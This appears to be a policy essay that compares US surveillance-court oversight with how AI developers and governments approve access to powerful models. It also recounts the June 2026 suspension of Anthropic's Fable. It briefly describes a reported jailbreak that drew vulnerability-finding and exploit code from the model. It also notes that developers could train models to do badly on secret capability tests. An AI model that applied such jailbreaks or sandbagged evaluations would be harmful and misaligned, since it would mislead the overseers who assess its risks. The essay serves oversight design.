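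If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop. The government then generally can't use what it collected as evidence, and can't use information about Americans for other purposes unless it points to a threat of death or serious injury. This gives officials a reason not to declare an emergency on weak evidence. But Congress has extended the deadline for applying, from 24 hours originally to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

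An AI developer could allow emergency access only when serious harm is likely before the on-duty reviewer can respond, and the access would help prevent it. A launch date would not count. One of a few named people would have to authorise the access and, as with an executive's override, could not use it themselves. They would write down the reason first, and the software would record every exchange and end the access after 12 hours. Nobody should be able to use this procedure to copy model weights to a less secure place, because a later refusal can't undo a leak.

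A reviewer who wasn't involved should examine the case the next working day. They should ask whether the emergency seemed real given what people knew at the time, and whether the request would have met the ordinary standard. If either answer is no, the board should be told, and the developer should close any remaining access, delete the answers unless investigators need them, and bar staff from using the results in other projects.

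These consequences are weaker than the ones in the surveillance law. The government often wants evidence that it can use later, so a ban on using it is a real penalty, but someone who wanted instructions for a weapon already has them. The developer therefore has to rely more on the narrow trigger and the second person. It should also avoid punishing honest mistakes, or staff may hesitate in a real emergency. Someone who invents an emergency should lose their access, and a manager who repeatedly authorises weak requests should lose the power to authorise any. If emergency requests rise from three a year to 30, either the ordinary review is too slow or people are using emergency requests to avoid it.

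### Letting AI read the applications

AI could save reviewers some time by checking that an application is complete, looking up the project and summarising the applicant's earlier access. If this cut a routine review from ten minutes to four, the developer would save 90 of its 450 hours. If AI approved every routine request by itself, the developer would save 150 hours, but no person would look at 900 of the 1,000 requests.

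The Utah study offers some evidence on errors, because the researchers used a language model called BERT to pick out the facts in each application. BERT was more than 98% accurate on 1,000 warrants set aside for testing, but it found no facts in 1,141 of the 25,601 applications, or about 4%. Its mistakes tended to be omissions, which a reviewer who reads only an AI summary can't notice. Today's models are far more capable than BERT, which dates from 2018. But the test measured only whether the software could find the facts, which is easier than judging whether they justify a request.

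High overall accuracy also means little here, since a program that approved everything would be right 99% of the time. A developer should ask what share of bad requests the software flags and how many good ones it flags by mistake.

AI should be able to send a routine request to a person for a closer look, but not to move a sensitive request into the routine tier. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of the 900 routine requests, and a person needed half an hour to clear each one, these false alarms would take up about 23 of the 90 hours saved. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, close to that of Anthropic's retrained classifier on advanced biology questions, they would take up all 90.

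## Conditions, later checks and tests of the reviewers

A reviewer who approves a request, with or without help from software, must still decide exactly what the applicant may do. In the model application, the reviewer approved the request but removed nearly two-thirds of the planned access to the newest model. Such limits help only if someone later checks whether people followed them.

### Narrowing the access

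The FISA court often approves requests on stricter terms than the government proposed. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts treats four kinds of changes to a proposed order as substantive. It separately counts partial denials, in which a judge approves some targets or methods but not others. Each of these has a counterpart in AI access.

| What a FISA judge can change | A similar change to an AI request |
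|---|---|
| Add or alter a duty to report to the court | The engineer must tell the reviewer within a day if anyone joins the project |
| Change the description of the target, phone line or property | Two named people and one model version, instead of "the testing team" |
| Change the rules on keeping and sharing what the government collects | The team deletes the saved answers once the release committee has met |
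| Shorten the surveillance | Five days instead of 14 |
| Approve only part of the request | The team may ask questions but not retrain the model |

Conditions on access can change whether the reviewer should approve a request. The earlier request had a one-in-five chance of being bad, so the reviewer should refuse it if a wrong approval does more than four times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Wrongly approving ninety days of unrestricted access might do ten times as much harm, so the reviewer should refuse that. But the reviewer should approve two weeks on an isolated machine if a wrong approval would then do only three times as much harm.

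A dishonest applicant will agree to any condition, so a condition reduces harm only if it is enforced. Software can enforce some conditions, such as admitting only two named people, blocking copying and closing the account on 15 March. A condition that the engineer will use the model "only for the misuse test" can be enforced only if somebody reads what the engineer asked. Reviewers should prefer limits that software can enforce, and they shouldn't approve a doubtful request just because the applicant signed a long list of promises.

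Automatic limits can fail too. The FBI must generally delete intercepted messages that nobody has reviewed within five years of the end of the programme year. A coding error in a November 2020 software update stopped it from deleting emails and chats without attachments, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The FBI wrongly kept about 72 million items. Its staff opened 130,514 items that should already have been deleted and passed on information from them 193 times. An AI developer can easily test its expiry dates by having someone try to log in the day after access ends.

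At renewal, the reviewer can check how the applicant behaved under the previous approval. The FISA court does this before it renews a surveillance programme, because an agency's record under the old rules is evidence of how it will follow the new ones. In December 2024 the government told the court that searches in one NSA system complied with the rules. In March 2025 the judge found that the evidence didn't fully support this and ordered more information, but renewed the programme.

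An AI reviewer could ask for the access log from the previous approval period before granting another. An engineer who opened the model on three days out of 14 hasn't shown a need for 14 more. The applicant should also explain why the remaining work requires the same model and people.

### One approval for 350,000 targets

Later checks matter most when a single approval covers many decisions that the reviewer never sees. Under Section 702, for example, the FISA court approves a yearly certification for surveillance of foreigners abroad rather than each target. The law review note *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains that the court also approves procedures for how analysts choose targets, what they may keep and share, and how they may search the messages collected.

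The government had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court receives only a few hundred individual applications a year, so it couldn't have examined each target. It does review the procedures closely, and in 2024 its judges decided three certifications and modified all three. But when judges approve the procedures, they can't know whether analysts will follow them.

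AI developers do something similar when they approve an organisation and let it choose the users. A security firm with 75 seats, or a life sciences company with thousands of exemptions, makes many decisions that the developer's reviewer doesn't see.

### Searches that nobody logged

When the US government monitors a foreign target, it also collects the messages Americans send to that target. Agencies can search the collection for a particular American without a warrant. A 2024 law requires FBI staff to record a reason for each such search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must then audit the search.

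All of this depends on the FBI recognising that a search has taken place. One of its systems had a "participants filter", which let an analyst pick a name from a list of people in contact with a target and read that person's messages. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that picking a name ran a new search of the raw data, with that person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting earlier results. The department didn't have the historical records to check whether these searches had been justified.

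The FBI switched the filter off and promised to notify the court before using it again. The FBI later turned it back on, after changes that the Justice Department approved, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian report on Wired's coverage.

On 17 March 2026 the court renewed the surveillance programme for another year but objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The ruling is classified, so the public knows about it mainly from anonymous sources and a few official remarks. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) cites a New York Times report on the court's reasoning, but Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed that report. According to the report, an analyst who filters a foreign target's results to show only one American's messages is in effect searching for that American, so the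 stricter rules apply. The court reportedly told the agencies to rebuild the tools.

Some reporters linked the ruling to Senator Ron Wyden's warning about a secret legal interpretation. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that his warning concerned a different classified opinion.

An analyst who may already read all of a target's messages reads fewer of them by filtering for one correspondent, which seems better for everyone else's privacy. That is a reasonable argument for such filters, but it doesn't excuse the participants filter, which ran a fresh search. Even a filter that only sorts results makes it easier to use a foreign target to read about an American.

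### The government's response

The government had until 16 April to fix the tools or appeal. According to unclassified talking points obtained by Nextgov/FCW, the court had found that the approach "could present deficiencies", and officials were studying how the order would affect their work. The Justice Department then decided to appeal, according to an unnamed source cited in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026).

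By late October nobody had announced the outcome, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The law had given officials until 13 September to release the ruling or an unclassified summary of it. Wyden and fellow senator Adam Schiff complained on 26 October that officials had released neither. The privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the ruling on 24 November.

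Eight days after the ruling, the government reported in a fact sheet that 98.9% of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules. It issued seven fact sheets on the programme that month, none of which included the court's findings.

Auditors can calculate such a figure only from logged searches. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a group that wants a warrant requirement, argues that the unlogged searches make both the compliance rates and the search totals unreliable. The FBI's official count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet. The fall may well reflect restraint, but some of the searches missing from the count could have been run through the filter.

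Unlogged searches could make the FBI's true compliance rate much lower than the published one. If the FBI logged 7,413 searches and 98.9% complied with the rules, about 80 did not. Suppose staff also ran the same number of searches without logging them. The true compliance rate could then be anywhere from about 49%, if all the unlogged searches broke the rules, to about 99%, if none did. Nobody has shown that most unlogged searches were improper, but the published rate can't rule it out.

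A low average error rate can also hide a bad office. Justice Department auditors checked 19,364 searches across 17 FBI field offices and found that 0.9% fell short of the required standard. In one office, 46 of 396 did, or nearly 12%.

### Surveillance under a law that has lapsed

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Surveillance continued because a transition rule keeps existing court orders in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The March order should run until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a court order based on probable cause for each target.

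Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse of Section 702 had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a renewal soon, in case internet companies stopped cooperating. Some members of Congress hoped to add a renewal to the annual defence bill. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to do so or whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans.

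An AI developer could face the same problem when it closes an access programme or tightens its rules, because approvals granted under the old rules may have months left. Letting them run is fair to people who have planned their work around them. But if the developer tightened the rules because the model turned out to be more dangerous, it should review the open approvals straight away. The approval form can warn applicants about this.

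### Comparing AI use with the approval

The developer's software should record activity at the model itself, not only the sessions people open through the official request page. Otherwise, an engineer who reaches the model through a test tool or an AI agent leaves no record. Anthropic's contractor platforms had a similar gap because one setting both switched off the filters and stopped the system from recording flagged exchanges.

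No user, including system administrators and executives, must be able to alter the log. The simplest way to ensure this is to send a copy of each entry immediately to a system that a different team controls. Each entry should include the number of the approval that permits the access, and a gap in the entries should set off an alarm. For outside customers, the developer should rely on its own server records rather than on customers' accounts of what their staff did.

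Software can then check most of the conditions for every exchange. The engineer's approval covers two people, one machine and five days in March, so a third name or a session on 16 March needs an explanation. Checking the purpose is harder because someone has to read the questions.

Suppose the engineer and the chemist have 1,000 exchanges with the newest model, and 50 have nothing to do with the misuse test. A checker who reads 60 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 50. If only one exchange is improper, the chance drops to 6%, and a dishonest user may need only one answer. An AI model can read all 1,000 exchanges and pass the odd ones to a person. The person should also read a random sample, because otherwise nobody will know what the AI misses.

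The engineer may have asked an unrelated, harmless question to see whether the machine was working, so the checker should ask about it before assuming misuse. People will accept the checks more readily if most of these conversations are short and friendly.

The results need to reach whoever approved the request. Reviewers rarely find out that they wrongly approved a request, so they can't learn from the mistake unless someone tells them. Once they know, they can also reread similar requests. If one contractor lied about working for a university, the reviewer should check the other applicants who named the same university.

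Reports can be late even when the rules set a deadline. The NSA has five business days to report certain problems, such as learning that a target is in the United States. In August 2024 it began moving to a new reporting system. Its late reports rose from 63 in the previous three months to 889 in the next three, with an average delay of about 11 business days. The government said the new system had delayed reports but had not caused more targeting mistakes. A late report about a stolen AI model would be much more serious. The software should therefore automatically send the reviewer a short notice at once, and staff can add the details later.

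### Taking access away

Anyone on the security team should be able to suspend access immediately, but only a reviewer should be able to restore it. Suspending an honest engineer for a day does little harm compared with what a thief may do if left connected that long. A suspended engineer should get a quick hearing, because a team that loses five days to a false alarm will be tempted to hide unusual work next time.

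Closing the account may not be enough, because the user may still have saved answers, access keys or a retrained version of the model, and may have sent files to colleagues. The FBI had this problem when it had to recall reports that used messages it should have deleted. A developer can make recall easier by keeping the answers in one folder and recording every copy. If the developer can't get the material back, as when a vaccine company has already downloaded its results, the reviewer should know this when deciding whether to approve access.

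### Undercover tests

Logs show what people did after they were approved, but a developer needs test requests to measure how often reviewers catch improper ones. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has run similar tests on several kinds of reviewer.

In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress how GAO had tested research-ethics boards, which must approve many medical trials before they begin. According to the trade publication BioWorld, Congress wanted to know whether the boards were approving studies without real scrutiny and whether researchers chose boards because they were quick and cheap. GAO invented a company, a medical device and a trial, and applied to three private boards for approval. The trial resembled a real proposal that reviewers had rejected a few years earlier, according to the Center for Genetics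 and Society's *Human research subjects protection*.

Two boards rejected the trial. Their members called it "awful" and "a piece of junk", and one said it was the riskiest thing they had seen on the board. The third, Coast IRB, thought the trial was "probably pretty safe" and approved it unanimously, ProPublica reported. Coast later said it saw weaknesses in a system it had believed was well protected.

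GAO also invented an ethics review board and got the US health department to approve an application that relied on it. AI developers that let outside vendors vet users should therefore test whether they would notice a fake vendor.

One approval in three tests is weak evidence about ethics boards in general, because the true rate of wrong approvals could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But applicants could choose their board, so a few careless boards were enough to cause harm. If each board had a one-in-three chance of approving a dangerous trial, an applicant who tried three boards would get approval about 70% of the time. Someone refused by one AI developer can likewise try another, which usually won't know about the refusal.

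GAO has also tested the licensing of radioactive materials, which criminals could use in a dirty bomb. In 2007 it reported that its investigators had obtained a genuine licence for an invented company in about a month. Regulators then tightened their vetting. In a second round of tests, reported in 2016, regulators refused two of three applications and granted the third. The investigators then used that licence to get sellers to agree to supply more material in total than it allowed. The vetting had probably improved, but nobody was comparing the purchases with the licence.

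### What a test result can prove

If the hypothetical developer submits 30 test requests in a year and the reviewers refuse them all, the true wrong-approval rate for such requests could still be almost 10%. Reviewers who approved one bad request in ten would refuse all 30 about 4% of the time.

The usual way to express this is a 95% upper limit, which is the highest rate that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing a result this good. If the reviewers make no mistakes in *n* tests, then

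upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

For 30 tests the exact limit is 9.5%. Reviewers who make a few mistakes leave much more room for doubt.

| Test requests | Wrongly approved | Observed wrong-approval rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 24% |
| 30 | 6 | 20% | 36% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1% |

A developer that wants to show a wrong-approval rate below 1% would need about 300 tests, which would add almost a third to the reviewers' workload. Most developers will have to accept a less precise estimate or, if the reviewers and rules haven't changed much, combine several years of tests.

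The result also depends on how hard the tests are. Reviewers might refuse 30 test requests that lack an end date, but this wouldn't show how they handle a convincing lie. Suppose the developer submits 15 obvious test requests and 15 subtle ones, and the reviewers refuse all the obvious ones but only six of the subtle ones, for an overall catch rate of 70%. If four of the year's ten real bad requests are obvious and six are subtle, the reviewers should catch about 64% of them. The developer should report the catch rates for obvious and subtle requests separately, because nobody knows the real mix.

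Good sources of test requests include past refusals, incidents at other companies and the ways that staff think they could cheat. Someone should write new test requests every year, because otherwise the reviewers may learn to recognise the old ones without getting better at spotting anything else.

Rereading real approvals is a poor substitute. If half of the ten bad requests get through and the reviewers approve all 990 good ones, five of the 995 approvals are bad. If a second reviewer rereads 100 approvals at random, the sample will include 0.5 bad ones on average, and there is a 59% chance that it includes none. The developer can improve these odds by having the second reviewer reread only sensitive approvals. Under the earlier sorting rule, 150 requests were sensitive, and eight were bad. If four of the eight got through, a random sample of 100 of the 146 sensitive approvals would include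 about 2.7 bad ones on average.

Rereading 100 approvals at three hours each would take about 300 hours, compared with 90 hours for 30 test requests. But rereading can reveal a real wrong approval in time to revoke it, which a test can't do. A developer could run the tests every year and reread a smaller number of sensitive approvals each month.

Tests may also improve the detection rate they are meant to measure, because people find things more reliably when they are less rare. Adding 30 test requests raises the share of bad files from 1% to about 4%. This is good for security, but reviewers may do worse again if the tests stop.

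### Keeping the reviewers' trust

Reviewers may reasonably resent colleagues who try to trick them. They may also start treating every unusual applicant as a possible test, which would hurt honest applicants with little paperwork. The developer can watch for this by including made-up requests that deserve approval and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

The organization running the review should tell reviewers in advance that it tests them, but not when. It should not use the results to rank them, because each reviewer sees too few tests. If four people share 30 tests, each sees seven or eight, and someone who refuses all eight could still have a wrong-approval rate of 31%. After a mistake, finding out what the reviewer couldn't see is usually more useful than a reprimand. For example, a reviewer who had no access to the staff records needs that access.

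The person who runs the tests should not report to the head of the review team, who would have a reason to choose easy tests. GAO's tests were credible partly because it worked for Congress rather than for the boards or the health department. An AI developer could have its internal auditors or an outside evaluator run the tests. Test requests shouldn't use a real laboratory's name without its consent, since a suspicious reviewer might blacklist it.

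Approving a test request must not give real access, so the account should lead to an empty system. The tester should tell the reviewer soon afterwards that it was a test. Two people outside the review team should hold the list of current tests, so that the security team can call them if an attacker who gets caught claims to be part of one.

### Figures to publish

The US government publishes more about Section 702 searches than any AI developer does about access requests. One of its most useful figures is the share of searches for Americans that returned any information. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* puts this at 38% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. An AI developer could likewise report how many approvals nobody used. A large number would mean that it is granting access too early or for too long.

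A yearly report from the hypothetical developer might contain these figures, all of them invented.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened to requests as first submitted | 780 approved unchanged, 170 narrowed, 30 withdrawn, 20 refused |
| Test requests refused | 15 of 15 obvious ones, 9 of 15 subtle ones |
| Made-up good requests refused | 1 of 20 |
| Sensitive approvals that a second reviewer would have refused | 2 of 60 |
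| Sessions with no matching approval | 12 of 9,400 |
| Approvals that nobody used | 85 |
| Access revoked for misuse | 4 cases, typically 2 days after the misuse began |
| Time for an incident report to reach the reviewer | Typically 1 working day, at longest 9 |
| Executive overrides and emergency approvals | 3 and 4 |
| Systems with incomplete logs | 1, a platform for contractors |

The last row affects how much readers can trust several other rows. If the contractors' platform doesn't record every session, the true number without an approval could be far higher than 12. A developer that discloses this gap will look worse than one that says nothing, so customers and regulators should ask every developer for this figure.

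Publishing a catch rate could also help attackers, since a rate of nine in 15 might encourage some of them to apply. The developer could give the full result to its board and outside evaluators immediately, and publish it a few months later, once it has had time to fix the weakness. It should never publish which tricks worked.

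## How governments approve access to powerful AI

The US government publishes yearly figures on its surveillance searches but almost nothing about how it decides who may use the most powerful AI models. In June 2026 it restricted one developer's models three days after their release and had another developer limit a launch. The public knows about these decisions mainly from an executive order, a few letters and the companies' own statements.

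### Eleven days in June

In May, President Trump nearly signed a stricter version of the order, which would have given the government 90 days with a model before release. The White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders phoned to object. Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit twelve days later, according to Tillipman (2026) in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*.

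The White House order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework. The test would measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next.

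The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The order also defines covered models only by their cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a dangerous biological virus would not be covered.

The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing of new models. It also gives nobody a right enforceable in court.

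Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received the Commerce Department's directive to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about why this happened, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way past Fable's safeguards) that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

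In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the government had presented only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, in which a user asks the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the technique find a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could also find.

Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. These are Anthropic's own tests, and the government hasn't published its evidence. But if the results are right, suspending Fable denied attackers very little. The government could reply that a trick exposing minor flaws might also expose serious ones, though it hasn't shown publicly that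 this one did.

### How the models came back

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". About 100 organisations got the model back, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again the next day.

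By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

The shutdown therefore led to a fix within 18 days. A company can train a new classifier while its model stays online, so whether the fix required a shutdown depends on whether Anthropic had refused to act, which is disputed.

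On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said that it had told the government which partners were taking part, and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described a stronger government role in a memo to staff, writing that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

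Telling the government who the customers are is very different from needing its approval for each one. Altman's memo is probably the better guide to which of these happened, because he was explaining to employees why they couldn't launch as planned. OpenAI had not expected to need government approval for each customer or to be limited to around 20 partners at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

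It was also unclear whose approval OpenAI needed. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the push for a phased release came from talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. Lutnick then phoned Altman even though OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials.

The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Most customers had waited at least 12 days.

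### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but didn't say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Uninvited companies didn't know the rules, and neither did US allies who wanted to know whether they could become trusted partners.

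The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of these records, which lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

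The government cited three exemptions for that document, covering classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged material such as internal advice and drafts. The exemption for privileged material is a poor fit for a finished policy that officials have already discussed with companies. Classified content may justify withholding some of the seven pages, but it is harder to believe that no paragraph is safe to publish. The administration had not released the framework by early December, so outsiders knew its title and length but not its rules.

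### How the American system measures up

The table applies the design features from earlier sections to the June directive and to the publicly known terms of the framework.

| | June directive | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control law, which may not cover online access | An executive order, with no new statute |
| Published criteria | None | None, and the threshold is classified |
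| Evidence | Amazon's report, which the government discussed with Anthropic verbally | Classified tests and early access to the model |
| Reasons | A letter with no details of the concern | Shared with developers "as appropriate" |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | The NSA director decides which models are covered, but nobody has said who decides on release |
| Deadline | None | Up to 30 days, with no public rule for what follows |
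| Appeal | Only limited access to the courts | None in the order |

The legal basis is weak but not absurd. Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without the usual public consultation, and Commerce had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that using one for Fable was a stretch because the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but applied to foreign nationals from every country.

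A bigger problem is that someone who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

Commerce could argue that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, which developers call distillation. But people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the same rule doesn't treat showing that program to a foreigner as an export. Rozenshtein suggests Commerce could also argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That argument would support blocking those answers,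 but it would support banning all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters don't work.

In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. A legal technology company sued over the directive on 23 June. Commerce has since lifted the controls, so a court may never settle the question.

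Developers also can't tell what would trigger another directive. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that Anthropic and the government settled the dispute through private letters, which produced no public standard for what started or ended it. The think tank worries that companies will share less about their models' weaknesses if doing so can get a model withdrawn.

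Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The June technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale would help both sides discuss a jailbreak using the same criteria. But the companies shouldn't decide alone what score justifies a shutdown, because they lose money from shutdowns.

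A government reviewer has one advantage over a developer's own reviewers because it doesn't sell the model. But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic before the June directive. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge temporarily blocked the label in March. The Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the June directive. The administration's allies denied that the dispute had played a part, and no public evidence proves that it did. Still, nobody can rule it out, because one side of the dispute made the decision and holds the evidence and reasons for it.

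The reviewers may also lack staff. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the civilian cybersecurity agency, one of three bodies responsible for setting up the tests, had lost a third of its workforce. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already completed more than 40 assessments of AI models under publicly announced agreements. After the order, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing results. Tillipman argues that the center should have kept the main role and set public standards, with the NSA contributing secret information about threats.

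The Brennan Center also asks what happens on day 31 if the government hasn't finished testing or still has objections. Formally, the developer can go ahead. That would resemble automatic approval when a reviewer misses a deadline, except that the government can still send an export-control letter the next day.

A company that receives such a letter has few ways to challenge it in court. The export-control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging government agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that the department exceeded its powers. Ordinary licence applications at least have deadlines and a way to escalate disagreements between departments, but Anthropic got its models back through negotiation.

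### The case for secrecy and speed

Some of this secrecy is justified. If developers knew the exact questions in a cyber test, they could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the "covered" label. Attackers could also learn from the methods and threat scenarios. Tillipman, a critic of the system, accepts that the government should keep the test itself confidential.

The government can publish the standard even if it keeps the tests secret. For example, it could say that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, but not reveal the networks used for testing. It could also publish who decides, how long they have and how to challenge the result, since none of this would help a hacker.

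The argument for speed is stronger. Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, and a jailbreak can spread online within hours. If officials believed that a jailbreak gave strangers the abilities of a model like Mythos, waiting weeks for a hearing would have been reckless. Axios, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, reported that one official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the system, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

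Urgency justifies restricting access before the evidence is complete, but the government still needs to present that evidence to justify keeping the restriction in place. The June directive had no follow-up requirement like the seven-day deadline for emergency surveillance, and Fable was offline for 18 days without any independent body examining the case.

The remedy was also very broad. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate responses. For example, it could have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique within 48 hours or to limit Fable's cybersecurity answers for a week. Most customers would then have kept the parts of the model they used.

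### When a voluntary system becomes a licence

Groups with quite different politics think the voluntary system is really a licence. The left-leaning Center for American Progress says so, as does *What Should Be Done* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendlier to the technology industry.

Their best evidence is that, by the administration's own account, it asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, and the export controls followed when Anthropic refused. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a limited launch that it said it didn't want. It may have had other reasons, and it had been talking to officials about the release since before the directive. But any developer could see that refusing might lead to similar restrictions.

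Tillipman describes a quieter way for the system to become compulsory, through the government contracts that the large AI developers all want. An agency choosing a supplier could give extra credit to companies whose models have gone through the framework, and later make this a condition of bidding. The government's security programme for cloud services developed similarly, beginning as guidance, then becoming a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and later becoming law. Suppliers that build on another company's model could then demand that the company put it through the framework, even if the company has no government contract itself.

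This is a prediction, and the June events had their effect without an agency making such a rule. But it explains why the order's promise not to create a licence offers limited protection, since a company that is legally free to release a model can still lose more by releasing it than by waiting.

Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. A published list of trusted partners, with reasons for choosing them, would let outsiders check for favouritism, as would a count of the organisations that asked for access and didn't get it.

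Several technology investors and executives have asked for the same thing for commercial reasons. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the investor Mark Pincus supports clear regulation but says it is hard to build a business around "a moving target". Sacks warns that restrictions could cost the US its lead over China. A clear rule with a short deadline would address much of the investors' complaint, but not Sacks's, because even a fast review delays a release.

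### Europe's rule for live facial recognition

European law gives more of these answers in advance. RUSI points out that the EU AI Act sets out the EU AI Office's powers to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. These powers let the office examine a model, but they don't require developers to get its approval before each release. The Act's rule on live facial recognition, where the police are the applicant, is a better example of prior approval.

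The EU AI Act bans police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places, with three exceptions. These systems identify people at a distance as they pass, usually by comparing faces on camera with a list. Police may use them to look for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack; or to find a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

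Even then, a country must first pass its own law allowing it, and can set stricter rules or allow none of the exceptions. The police must assess the effect on people's rights and register the system. For each use, they must then send a request explaining their reasons to a court or an independent administrative authority, whose decision is binding.

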